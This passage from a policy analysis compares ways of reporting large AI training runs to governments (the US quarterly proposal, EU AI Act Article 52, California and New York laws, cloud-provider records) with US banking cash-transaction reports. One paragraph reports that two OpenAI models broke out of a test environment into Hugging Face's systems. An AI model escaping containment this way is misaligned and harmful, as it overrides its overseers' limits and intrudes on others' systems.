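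| Scaling experiments (small trial runs) | 2 to 6 weeks before | An estimate of compute based on measurements | Prepare tests and staff |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | Final settings and a confident estimate | Ask for better security before valuable weights exist |
| Starting | Day 0 | Actual speed | Follow progress and ask to test early versions |
| Finishing | Typically 2 to 6 months later | Exact total and first full test results | Test the model before release |

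Erben and colleagues prefer a first notice when the developer commits the chips, because the estimate is reliable by then and most of the computing has yet to be done. In their table they estimate that this gives two weeks' warning or less, but elsewhere they write of one to three weeks, or three to four. They would follow the first notice with a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final.

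The best reporting date also depends on what officials intend to do. If a regulator needs four weeks to set up its tests, it has to receive the report at least four weeks before the model is complete. In the example, a report on day 117 would leave 59 days, which is enough.

### Quarterly reports on plans

President Biden's 2023 AI order imposed duties on developers as well as cloud providers. It told the Commerce Department to collect information, on an ongoing basis, from companies developing dual-use foundation models or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries the military depends on. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and in September it proposed making such reporting a regular requirement.

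Under that proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would have to email the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same requirement would apply to acquiring a cluster with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second. Notices would be due on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15, each covering plans for the following six months.

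The reporting duty applied to US companies and to anyone in the United States. American developers would have reported on themselves, while the cloud proposal would have had providers report on foreign developers. Neither would have covered a foreign company training on its own chips abroad.

The quarterly email only had to identify the planned activity. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. They had to cover at least:

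- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, which means structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response;
- anything else about the model's reliability or its risks to national security.

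Before training, a company could describe its security plans but would have no red-team results for the new model. The reporting duty repeated every quarter, so the Bureau could ask for those results later. Commerce would have received reports before, during and after the run under a single rule.

The six-month look-ahead is the proposal's main strength. A developer that planned its run well in advance would first report it three to six months before the start. In the example, that report would be due on October 15, 2026, 137 days before training began. If the developer decided only on January 20 to start on March 1, its first report would be due on April 15, the 46th day of the run.

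The draft also covers plans to conduct a run of more than 10^26 operations within six months, but doesn't specify whether the run has to start or cross the threshold in that period. The October notice would cover the six months to April 15. The run would have started by then but would not cross the threshold until June 25, so if the crossing has to fall within the six months, the company could wait until January to report it.

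The draft also does not define what counts as a plan. It defines "knowledge", the export-control term that Commerce also used in its cloud proposal, but does not use the word in the reporting duty. Companies consider many runs that they never carry out, so a cautious company might report every serious idea, while another might wait until it had signed a contract for the chips.

Commerce expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is some 330 hours each, which is little for a company spending more than $100 million on a run. The content of the reports was a greater concern, and Commerce called it "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A leaked notice of a planned run would reveal the timing of an unannounced product to competitors. Red-team results might show how a model could help someone build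 a biological weapon, so leaking them would still be dangerous long after the product was public.

Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Defense Production Act still allows the government to collect such information, so another administration could revive the idea without a new statute.

### Two weeks from knowing

The EU's rule is in force. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and treats such models as posing systemic risk. The duty to report falls on the model's developer, which the Act calls its "provider", and not on the cloud company. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the law as of July 2026, the developer must notify the Commission "without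 delay" and within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

The second half of that sentence makes a crossing report close to a planning report. In the example, the run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 12. If the developer had not expected this, its notice would be due by day 26. But a developer that rents 25,000 H100s for six months expects to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If it first knew this when it committed the chips on February 15, its notice would be due by March 1, the day training started.

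The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. A developer whose estimate meets the threshold has to notify the Commission. Otherwise, it has to keep tracking the model's actual and expected compute use during training and for as long as the model exists.

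A developer can estimate a training run's compute from its plans alone, using either method described earlier. In the example, the planned chips, utilization and duration give 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A plan to train a model with a trillion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens would give the same figure.

The notice has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method, including any approximations. Erben and colleagues also wanted details such as the number and type of chips, expected utilization, shortest and longest likely duration, and a timeline with milestones. They mention a proposal that developers predict their model's test scores before full training, so that a regulator can judge how well the developers understand the model. The Commission's shorter list requires companies to disclose less, but officials would need some of the missing details to check the estimate.

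Article 52 refers to the moment when it "becomes known" that a model will meet the condition. The Commission's guidelines set a lower standard, under which a notice may be due once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet it. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the article more narrowly. The difference hardly matters for a run 15 times over the threshold, but it does for a developer that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP and is considering a few extra weeks of training.

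A developer can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. This is difficult before the model exists, but the Commission accepts forecast test scores as evidence. It doesn't accept the argument that planned safeguards will make a model with high-impact capabilities safe enough to exempt. Making the argument doesn't suspend the developer's other duties, such as assessing risks and protecting the model against theft.

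Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission, but doesn't require it to get permission or wait for an answer before training. The notice gives the Commission time to ask questions and prepare. It can also eventually make the model's status public, because the Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission could enforce it with fines only from August 2, 2026. Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the company.

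The duty applies only to models for the EU market. These include models offered through an online service and some that a company uses only internally, if they are essential to a service it sells. A company that trains a model purely for research or for a customer outside the EU may never have to notify the Commission.

### What a cloud provider can report

The cloud provider in the example knows from the contract that it has reserved 25,000 H100s for one customer for 176 days. Running at full 16-bit speed, those chips could perform almost 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The provider therefore knows before the run starts that the customer could cross 10^26 FLOP, but not what the customer will use the chips for.

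A law could require the provider to submit a forecast based on the reservation. The forecast would arrive as early as a developer's notice and would be harder to falsify, because the provider has to set aside the chips. However, it would also cover many customers that aren't training large models. To learn what a customer intends, officials have to ask the customer, either directly or through the provider.

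A developer can leave a run out of its notice or understate its size, and Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use cloud providers' data to check the notice. They think it unclear whether the AI Act gives officials the authority to obtain those data. Without them, the Commission can ask the developer for documents and check that its figures agree with each other. A developer that lies carefully can make its own figures agree, but would find it much harder to make them match a cloud company's bills.

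If the provider reported only after measuring a crossing and had 15 days to file, the period Commerce proposed for its cloud reports, the government would receive the report on day 132, with 44 days left in the run. On the cluster of 200,000 H100s mentioned earlier, the same run would finish in 22 days, about a week before the report was due. As clusters grow, reports triggered by a measured crossing will arrive after training ends, and officials can get advance warning only from plans or reservations.

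### Reports at release

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It doesn't require a developer to tell the state when a run starts, crosses the threshold or ends. The developer instead has to publish a report by the day it releases the model, covering, among other things, its intended uses and restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million also have to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They can leave out trade secrets.

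A developer that publishes its report when it releases a model can describe what the model does, which it couldn't do in a notice filed before training. Independent researchers can then check its claims. The report is also less sensitive, because the developer chooses what to reveal about a product it is about to sell. But officials who first learn of a model on its release date can't do much about how the developer trained it, and if the developer has published the weights, they can't recall the model either.

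A company might also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. California partly covers this by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of discovering them. The state can't work out from these reports when a particular training run took place.

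New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Like California's law, it does not require developers to report the training run itself.

### One run on a calendar

The table shows where these reports would fall in the example run if Commerce's 2024 proposal were in force and the developer released the model in the United States and Europe 60 days after training ended.

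| Date | Point in the run | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2026 | 137 days before the start | Developer's first quarterly notice under the US proposal |
| January 15, 2027 | 45 days before the start | Second quarterly notice, with firmer plans |
| March 1 | Start | Developer's EU notice, if it committed the chips on February 15 |
| March 26 | Day 26 | EU notice, if the developer learned only on day 12 that it had passed 10^25 |
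| April 15 | Day 46 | Third quarterly notice |
| July 10 | Day 132 | Cloud provider's report, 15 days after the run passes 10^26 |
| July 15 | Day 137 | Fourth quarterly notice |
| August 23 | Day 176, end of training | None |
| October 22 | 60 days after the end | Public reports under the California and New York laws |

The October notice would give officials the most time but the least reliable information, since the developer might not yet have settled the model's design. The EU notice would include a good estimate of the run's size and arrive before the developer had used much computing power. That is probably the best single date for a regulator that mainly wants to check security and arrange tests. The cloud provider's report would arrive much later but would depend least on the developer's word.

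### Cancelled and revised runs

If the developer is unhappy with the model and stops training on day 90, after about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a provider that reports only runs that cross 10^26 FLOP would not report this one. Under the US proposal, Commerce would have known of the plan since October and would have a record of the run even though it never reached the threshold. The partly trained model might still matter, because it would have used more than three times as much computing as GPT-4.

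If the developer had no other large runs, it would have to confirm that by email in each of the next seven quarters, until January 2029. Each email could be one sentence long, and the draft doesn't require the developer to explain why it stopped. Commerce presumably wanted to keep track of companies that were between runs.

Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notice. If a developer abandoned the run and deleted the model, the Commission would still hold a notice about a model it could no longer classify. If the developer instead released the partly trained model in the EU, the usual duties would apply, since 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the EU threshold.

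Quarterly reporting works well for runs planned long in advance, but notice can come too late when a developer decides to extend a run already under way. Suppose a developer plans to use 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which requires no quarterly notice, and decides on May 20 to continue to 1.5 × 10^26. The run passes the 10^26 threshold on June 25, but the next quarterly notice isn't due until July 15. A two-week rule like the EU's, set at the same threshold, would require a notice by June 3, 22 days before the run crosses it.

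Some models cross a threshold long after the main training run. The Commission counts the compute from a developer's later work on a model toward that model's total. If a developer pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and used another 1.5 × 10^24 to improve it a year after release, the total would pass 10^25 and the developer would have to notify the Commission. If another company improves the model, the Commission generally treats that company as responsible for the modified model only if the changes use more than a third of the original compute.

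Under the US proposal, if the Bureau found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it, and the Bureau could send it back repeatedly. The company would have seven days to answer follow-up questions, with extensions available. The draft didn't require a company that discovered its own error to correct it immediately, so a change of plan could wait for the next quarterly notice. The cloud proposal set a 15-day deadline for such corrections.

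The EU's clearest duty to correct a report applies after the Commission has accepted a developer's argument that its model is not a systemic risk. The developer must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially or the information turns out to have been seriously wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. Article 52 doesn't expressly require a developer to update its original compute estimate. If a developer reported 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and then used ten times as much, the Commission might learn of the difference only by asking for the model's technical documentation, which the developer must keep current.

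## What the government learns under each design

Suppose a cloud provider has a million customers with one account each. Over the past 12 months, three used more than 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold, and thirty used more than half that much but stayed under it. Two of the thirty have the same parent company, so a law that adds up related companies' use would count them together as a fourth customer over the threshold. About 200 customers, including these 33, rented more than 1,000 AI chips. Nearly everyone else rented ordinary servers. One small customer used its server to attack a hospital last year and then closed the account.

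The table shows what officials could learn under the simplest version of each of the four arrangements. In these versions, the provider-held records include owners and usage totals, the periodic reports are quarterly and cover customers with more than 1,000 chips, and the government-held register lists owners but not usage.

| Question | Event report only | Provider-held records | Periodic reports on large users | Government-held register |
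|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who crossed the threshold? | Three names, within weeks | Three names, if officials ask | Three names, after the quarter ends | No answer |
| Who came near it? | No answer | Thirty names, if officials ask | Thirty names, after the quarter ends | No answer |
| Who was a customer last year? | Only those that crossed | Anyone, until the provider deletes the file | Only the large users | Everyone, if officials keep old entries |
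| Who rented the server used in the attack? | No answer | The name in the file | No answer | A name, once the provider has matched the server to an account |
| Do two customers share an owner? | Only if both crossed | Yes, for customers of the same provider | Only for large users | Yes, even at different providers |
| If no report arrives, did nothing happen? | Probably no large run, if the provider counts well | Unknown until officials ask | Probably no customer above 1,000 chips | Unknown, since entries don't show usage |

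Adding usage to the register would let officials find large training runs, but the government would hold the usage history of a million customers to find the three responsible for those runs.

The register is less useful after an attack than it looks. The hospital knows only the internet address of the server that attacked it. The provider's logs show which customer had that address that day, so investigators have to ask the provider anyway. A provider with a verified file could give them the customer's name at the same time.

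A register is best at finding shared owners. If the two related companies had rented from different providers, neither provider could have connected them, and officials using provider-held records would have needed a reason to ask both. The register would have shown the link immediately if both providers had recorded the parent company correctly.

### How many reports to expect

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models from 12 developers that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. The newest is from mid-2025. Only two, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. The list omits xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI still named in September 2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If every developer had rented its chips and each run had triggered one report, a threshold of 10^26 would have produced about three reports worldwide by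 the time Grok 4 came out.

These counts are rough because many developers don't disclose how much computing they use. When Epoch AI infers the amount from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 but calls that figure speculative, so the model could be below the threshold. GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, could be above it. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't rule out being above it. Its own figures for Grok 3 differ, with 4.6 × 10^26 in the list and 3.5 × 10^26 in other data. Event reports would give officials a much more reliable count than the best outside researchers have.

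The number of models above any fixed threshold is growing quickly. The table gives median forecasts from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
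| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030.

Both forecasts may be too high. Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of all AI computing in 2025 and 2026 would go to training models that developers release. The share is probably lower, given how much computing goes to inference and experiments. Very large training runs have also improved models less than some developers hoped. According to Transformer, Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller ones.

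Cloud providers would not send a report for every model in these forecasts. Google and Meta made eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list and presumably train mostly on their own chips. Some of the other developers are Chinese companies that may never use an American provider. But there could also be reports on customers that crossed the threshold without a single large run.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, though the range is wide (6 to 35). An agency could plan its staffing around such a steady number. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid doesn't become harmless when a bigger one appears, so a moving threshold makes sense only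 if the main worry is the newest and most capable models.

### False alarms and the work of reading reports

Suppose one of the three customers above the threshold only ran a popular chatbot. A third of the event reports would then be false alarms, but an official could resolve this in an afternoon by asking the customer. If the law halved the threshold, the provider would report 33 customers, and officials could still look into each one.

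The quarterly list would have about 800 entries a year, of which only 12 would concern the three customers that crossed the threshold. At an hour each, one person could read all 800 in less than half a year. Most entries would be false alarms if officials wanted to find only large training runs, but the list would also show them which companies were growing toward the threshold.

At ten minutes an entry, a register of a million customers would take more than 80 people a full year to read, so officials would search it with software. If the software wrongly matched one customer in a thousand to a name on a sanctions list, officials would have 1,000 false matches to clear up. If providers held the records, they would have the same false matches, but they could resolve most of them before the customers' names reached the government.

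Egan and Heim use the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects reports from banks, to give a sense of scale. The 2024 federal budget included $229 million for FinCEN, with funding for 350 staff. An agency a tenth of that size could assign one person to each of the 34 models that Kumar and Manning expect to pass 10^26 FLOP in 2028. The EU's lower threshold would cover nearly 50 new models that year, which is still manageable. Kumar and Manning nevertheless warn that the growing numbers could strain governments, and a single report could start a long inquiry.

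An agency that receives few reports can still have too few people who understand them. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) doubted that the reports in Commerce's 2024 proposal would give officials enough information to judge a model's risks or decide what to do about them. In Europe, where the reporting duty is in force, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism that the Commission enforces the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

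### What the absence of reports shows

An official learns more from the absence of an event report about a developer when providers report more of the runs they should. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a developer trained a model above the threshold on rented chips last year, and no report has arrived. The table shows how much the lack of a report should change that estimate, if providers never report runs that didn't happen.

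| Share of such runs that providers report | Chance that the developer trained one anyway |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |

The first row is plausible for a company that rents openly from one large provider. The last row might describe a company that splits its work among several providers and uses false names. The absence of a report is therefore good evidence about honest developers but very weak evidence about the developers officials worry about most.

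Nobody knows what share of relevant runs developers disclose. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on companies' own figures, and none includes an independent technical check that developers disclosed every relevant run. The provisional agreement on the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Algolia's *AI Act*, lets the Commission designate a model "of which it has not been notified", but the Commission must first find out that the model exists.

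The government also learns nothing from the lack of a report when the law doesn't cover the event. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, as a systemic risk, although its developer trained it with only about 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of 10^26, so the developer wouldn't have to file an event report at either level. According to *Beyond Training*, neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US one addresses inference, so a company could run an existing model on any number of chips without crossing either.

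In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Officials would not have learned of the break-in from a report on the size of a training run, and a customer register would at most have shown them that OpenAI rented computing. They would need a separate rule requiring companies to report incidents.

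A law could require each provider to report every quarter, even when no customer has crossed the threshold. The provider would either name the customers that crossed or certify that it had added up its customers' use and found no crossings. Officials could then tell a provider that had found none from one that had never counted, and could penalize a false certificate.

Direct questions work in a similar way, which is an advantage of provider-held records over event reports alone. Officials could ask the provider whether anyone had used more than 10^26 FLOP in the past year, and the provider would have to answer, but officials have to know what to ask. The EU already questions AI developers this way. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use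 Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes questions to leading developers about model security and outside testing, and others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers can be fined.

### Looking back

Many concerns about a customer arise long after it has left. Suppose a company rents 5,000 H100s for 200 days in 2027, uses about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, and closes its account that December. In June 2029, investigators learn that the company was a front for a laboratory under US sanctions.

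If the law requires only event reports, the government has no report on the company, because the company used only a third of the threshold amount. The provider measured that usage at the time, but if it kept only a rolling 12-month total, the last of that usage dropped out of the total in December 2028. The provider may still have old bills, under whatever name the company gave.

If the law requires providers to keep records for two years after an account closes, as Commerce proposed, the file exists until December 2029. Investigators can still get the verified owners, the payment source and, if the law covers usage, the amount of computing used, but they could not have done so six months later.

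Periodic reports would do best in this case. Officials would already have the company's name, owner and usage on file from 2027, and could look them up without alerting anyone at the provider. A register would give them the name, the owner and other companies with the same parent, but would not show that the company had rented enough chips to train a substantial model.

All four arrangements miss customers that a provider turned away. Egan and Heim want providers to record the large requests they refuse, as well as those they accept, to help later investigations. If the front company had failed one provider's checks and then rented from another under a new name, the first provider's record of the refusal might be the only one linking the two names.

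How long providers keep records therefore matters as much as which records they keep. If the period is short, the records will still exist when a hospital notices within three months that patient files were stolen, but not when a front company is discovered after three years. Each additional year helps with fewer cases and increases the number of customer records that a thief could steal.

### The privacy argument and the security argument

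The privacy argument for collecting less starts from the fact that only 33 of the million customers came anywhere near the threshold. The rest would include newspapers, political campaigns, medical practices and people running a personal website. Their files would show who they are, how they pay and roughly where they log in from. If nobody creates the files, thieves can't steal them and a later government can't search them for some new purpose.

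People outside the United States have another reason to object, because they would be giving their details to US companies under US law. Allison and Triolo describe a group of French AI experts who warned President Macron that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets. They compare the likely reaction to the anger in France over the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that made it easier for US courts to obtain data on servers abroad.

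Defenders of provider-held records can reply that providers already collect most of this information. The law would mainly require them to verify it and keep it for a fixed time, and the government would still have to ask for each file. This is a good reply to fears of a government database but a much weaker one to worries about theft. A verified identity is worth more to a thief than a nickname and a prepaid card, and providers would have to keep old files they might otherwise delete.

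Allison and Triolo suggest an arrangement that would send less information to Washington. AI developers would report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. Cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had filed its notice. US officials would rely on allied governments to tell them which developers had crossed the compute threshold, and would need another way to deal with developers from countries outside the agreement.

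The security argument for keeping more records is that nobody can tell in advance which of the million files will matter. Investigators can follow up a false alarm about a large customer at any time, but they can't verify the identity of a customer who left a year ago.

Critics can reply, as ITIF did with Volt Typhoon, that skilled attackers use other people's accounts. The SolarWinds hack, which preceded President Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers, is another example. Allison and Triolo write that operators linked to Russia got into government networks partly by hijacking Microsoft's managed cloud services. When an account is hijacked, its customer file leads investigators to the owner, who is another victim. The objection is strong when the attackers are foreign intelligence services but weaker when they are ordinary criminals.

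A narrower rule could keep much of the security benefit. Besides the few records that a threshold duty needs, providers would keep every customer's login addresses and the log that matches each server's address to an account. After the hospital attack, investigators would have a card number and a list of login addresses to pursue, but not a verified name.

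## Currency transaction reports in banking

American banks have used both threshold reports and standing customer records for more than twenty years. They file currency transaction reports (CTRs) on large cash transactions and keep an identity file on every account holder, including those who never use cash. Compute thresholds are too new for anyone to know how many reports they would produce, who would read them or what they would cost, but CTRs have a fifty-year record.

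Much of the evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. For *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), GAO analyzed ten years of filings, surveyed the 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to them, and interviewed staff at 13 banks and credit unions.

### From the counter to the database

*Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, a regulation published online in the eCFR, requires a financial institution to report each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment in cash "of more than $10,000", so a deposit of exactly $10,000 needs no report.

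Since 1987 a bank has also had to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 of cash in, or of cash out, in one business day. If a restaurant owner deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank reports $11,000. If she deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000, the bank reports nothing, because it totals cash in and cash out separately.

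The words "by or for" cover both the person making the transaction and the person whose money it is. A bookkeeper who deposits $6,000 for one client and $5,000 for another has deposited $11,000 in total, so the bank has to file a report even though neither client passed the threshold.

Before completing a reportable transaction, the bank must check the identity of the person at the counter, usually from a driver's license or passport. Writing "known customer" on the form is not enough. The bank also records the name, account number and taxpayer number of anyone that person is acting for.

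The currency transaction report has 57 fields. The bank can't file it without the names, addresses and identification numbers of the people involved. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, expects the bank to fill in other fields, such as occupation and gender, if it already knows the answer. eCFR's *Filing of reports* gives the bank 15 days to file. The bank keeps its own copy for five years. The government's copy can last much longer, because until mid-2024 FinCEN's policy was to keep reports available to investigators indefinitely.

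A bank can stop filing currency transaction reports on customers that are other banks, government bodies or companies listed on a major stock exchange. It can also exempt some unlisted businesses that deal in cash regularly, unless they earn more than half their revenue from activities such as gambling, sending money abroad or selling cars.

Some banks collect information on cash transactions below the reporting threshold, because a teller who takes $4,000 from somebody in the morning can't know whether the same person will bring $7,000 in the afternoon. Some identify everyone who makes a cash transaction. One large bank told the auditors that it starts at $500, and its staff said it often collects information that never goes into a report. Three others wait until a single transaction passes $10,000, the legal threshold. A cloud provider would also need a cutoff below its reporting threshold,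 because it can't know in advance whether a customer's later use will push the total over.

### Why banks ended up with both

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Congress passes the Bank Secrecy Act, which calls for reports that are highly useful to investigators but sets no dollar amount |
| 1972 | Treasury sets the threshold at $10,000 |
| 1986 | Congress makes it a crime to split up cash transactions to avoid a report |
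| 1987 | Treasury tells banks to add up each person's transactions in a day |
| 1992 | Congress authorizes suspicious activity reports |
| 1997–1998 | Treasury lets banks exempt some customers from CTRs |
| 2001 | Congress passes the PATRIOT Act, which leads to customer identification programs at all banks from 2003 |
| 2018 | Banks have to start identifying the owners of companies that open accounts |
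| 2021 | Congress creates a government register of company owners |
| 2026 | Treasury permanently removes US companies from the register |

Banks filed CTRs for three decades before they had to run a general program for identifying customers. This is good evidence that an event report can work without a standing identity file on every customer. It isn't conclusive, because a bank in 1972 already knew more about its depositors than a cloud provider knows about somebody with an email address and a prepaid card. The 1970 act also made banks keep records such as copies of checks. (The Supreme Court upheld the cash reports in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* in 1974, and held in *United States v. Miller* two years later that depositors could not use the Fourth Amendment to keep their banks' records from investigators.)

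A currency transaction report (CTR) shows that somebody moved a lot of cash but not whether the money is suspect, and usually it isn't. Grocery stores, restaurants and gas stations are among the businesses that appear most often. A launderer who moves money by wire, or keeps each deposit at $9,000, doesn't trigger a CTR.

Congress responded in 1992 by letting Treasury require a report whenever a bank suspected illegal activity. A suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on the bank's judgment, and the bank must explain in writing what looked wrong. The usual minimum is $5,000, or $2,000 for some kinds of business, according to Mondaq's *The "Streamline Act" Seeks To Raise Reporting Thresholds*. SARs cover wire transfers and checks as well as cash, and they cover customers who seem to be avoiding a CTR.

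Treasury could have dropped or narrowed the currency transaction report (CTR) at that point, but changed it very little. Of the 13 banks and credit unions that GAO interviewed, seven said that replacing CTRs entirely with suspicious activity reports (SARs) would do the most to reduce their workload. An estimated 90% of law enforcement agencies could have used SARs in place of CTRs in the previous three years, and 64% would have worked about as efficiently.

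Under the PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, banks must collect a name, address, date of birth and identification number from each person who opens an account, and verify that person's identity. They must keep the information for five years after the account closes, compared with the two years the Commerce Department proposed for cloud customers in 2024.

Under a rule in force since 2018, a bank has to identify each person who owns at least 25% of a company that is its customer, and one person who runs the company. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains that the bank has to verify that the named owner exists, but can accept the customer's word that he owns the company unless it has reason to doubt it. A cloud provider with the same duty would have caught the startup in the earlier example if the startup had honestly named its new parent, but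 not if it had named a front man with a genuine passport.

Banks used to repeat the ownership check every time a company opened another account. FinCEN relaxed this in February 2026, so a bank can now check once and look again only if it learns something that casts doubt on the answer or its own risk procedures call for it. A proposal of November 17, 2026 would make that change permanent. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) points out that the proposal also expressly allows banks to collect information on whether owners have lawful immigration status and permission to work. The proposal doesn't require this, but critics of standing records can fairly cite it as an example of officials finding another use for files that Congress justified as a defense against terrorism and money laundering.

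Investigators also have a way to search bank files that the cloud proposals lack. Through FinCEN's "314(a)" program, an investigator can have financial institutions across the country check whether they hold accounts for a suspect in a money laundering or terrorism case, while the files stay with the institutions. A similar program for cloud customers would let officials find a company's accounts at several providers without knowing which providers to ask. The 314(a) program is slower than a database, though. Two thirds of the agencies surveyed could have used it instead of CTRs, but only a quarter thought it would have been about as efficient.

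The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN for a government register. Lawsuits followed, and Treasury stopped enforcing the law against US companies in March 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the requirement a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners". In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies and said it would delete the information that Americans had already sent, according to National Law Review's *2026 Updates to Corporate Transparency Act*. The United States has tried event reports, provider-held records and a government register on the same problem, and has mostly abandoned only the register.

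### Who reads 20 million reports

Financial institutions filed 20.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). That is about 56,000 CTRs a day.

Investigators open very few currency transaction reports (CTRs). Of the 167 million CTRs that institutions filed from 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened about 9 million, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's search portal. Even among reports filed in 2014, agencies had opened only 7.6% after nine years. Several large agencies also copy the data into their own systems. Including reports opened in those systems, agencies opened about 4 million of the ten years' reports in 2023, which is less than 3%.

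These figures are only a rough guide to how much investigators use the reports. They can overstate use because an investigator can download 5,000 reports in one session without reading any, and the system that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) investigators use logs an access whenever somebody loads a page that includes CTR data. They can also understate use because an investigator can read the main details in a list of search results, which the portal's statistics don't count.

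Some of the most frequently opened reports are probably among the least useful. In 2023 agencies opened 52% of the reports that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of those naming five or fewer. A report with more names matches more searches. These long reports result from the duty to add up transactions, and investigators complained that they group unrelated people together. One large bank had reports with more than 750 parties, which it split by region to fit everything in.

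An estimated 96% of the agencies had used CTRs since 2021, and 91% called them important to investigations or prosecutions. The agencies mostly search by name for people they already suspect, and a CTR often reveals a bank account they didn't know about. It can also show who physically carried the cash, which ordinary bank records may not.

CTRs less often start an investigation. IRS criminal investigators traced an average of about 35 cases a year to them from 2020 to 2022, when institutions were filing about 18 million reports a year, or roughly one case for every half million reports. Most other agencies don't track such results, so the true yield is higher by an unknown amount. Earlier in 2024, GAO found that the government doesn't collect comprehensive data on financial crime across agencies, which makes it hard to tell whether any of these efforts work.

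Officials also argue that a report can be useful even if nobody opens it. Criminals know about the $10,000 rule and try to avoid it, for example by making many small deposits, which can attract a bank's attention. Financial institutions noted more than 900,000 instances of suspected transaction splitting in their suspicious activity reports (SARs) every year from 2019 to 2023. The argument is plausible but partly circular, since many of those customers were suspicious only because they were avoiding the report.

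### What the reports cost

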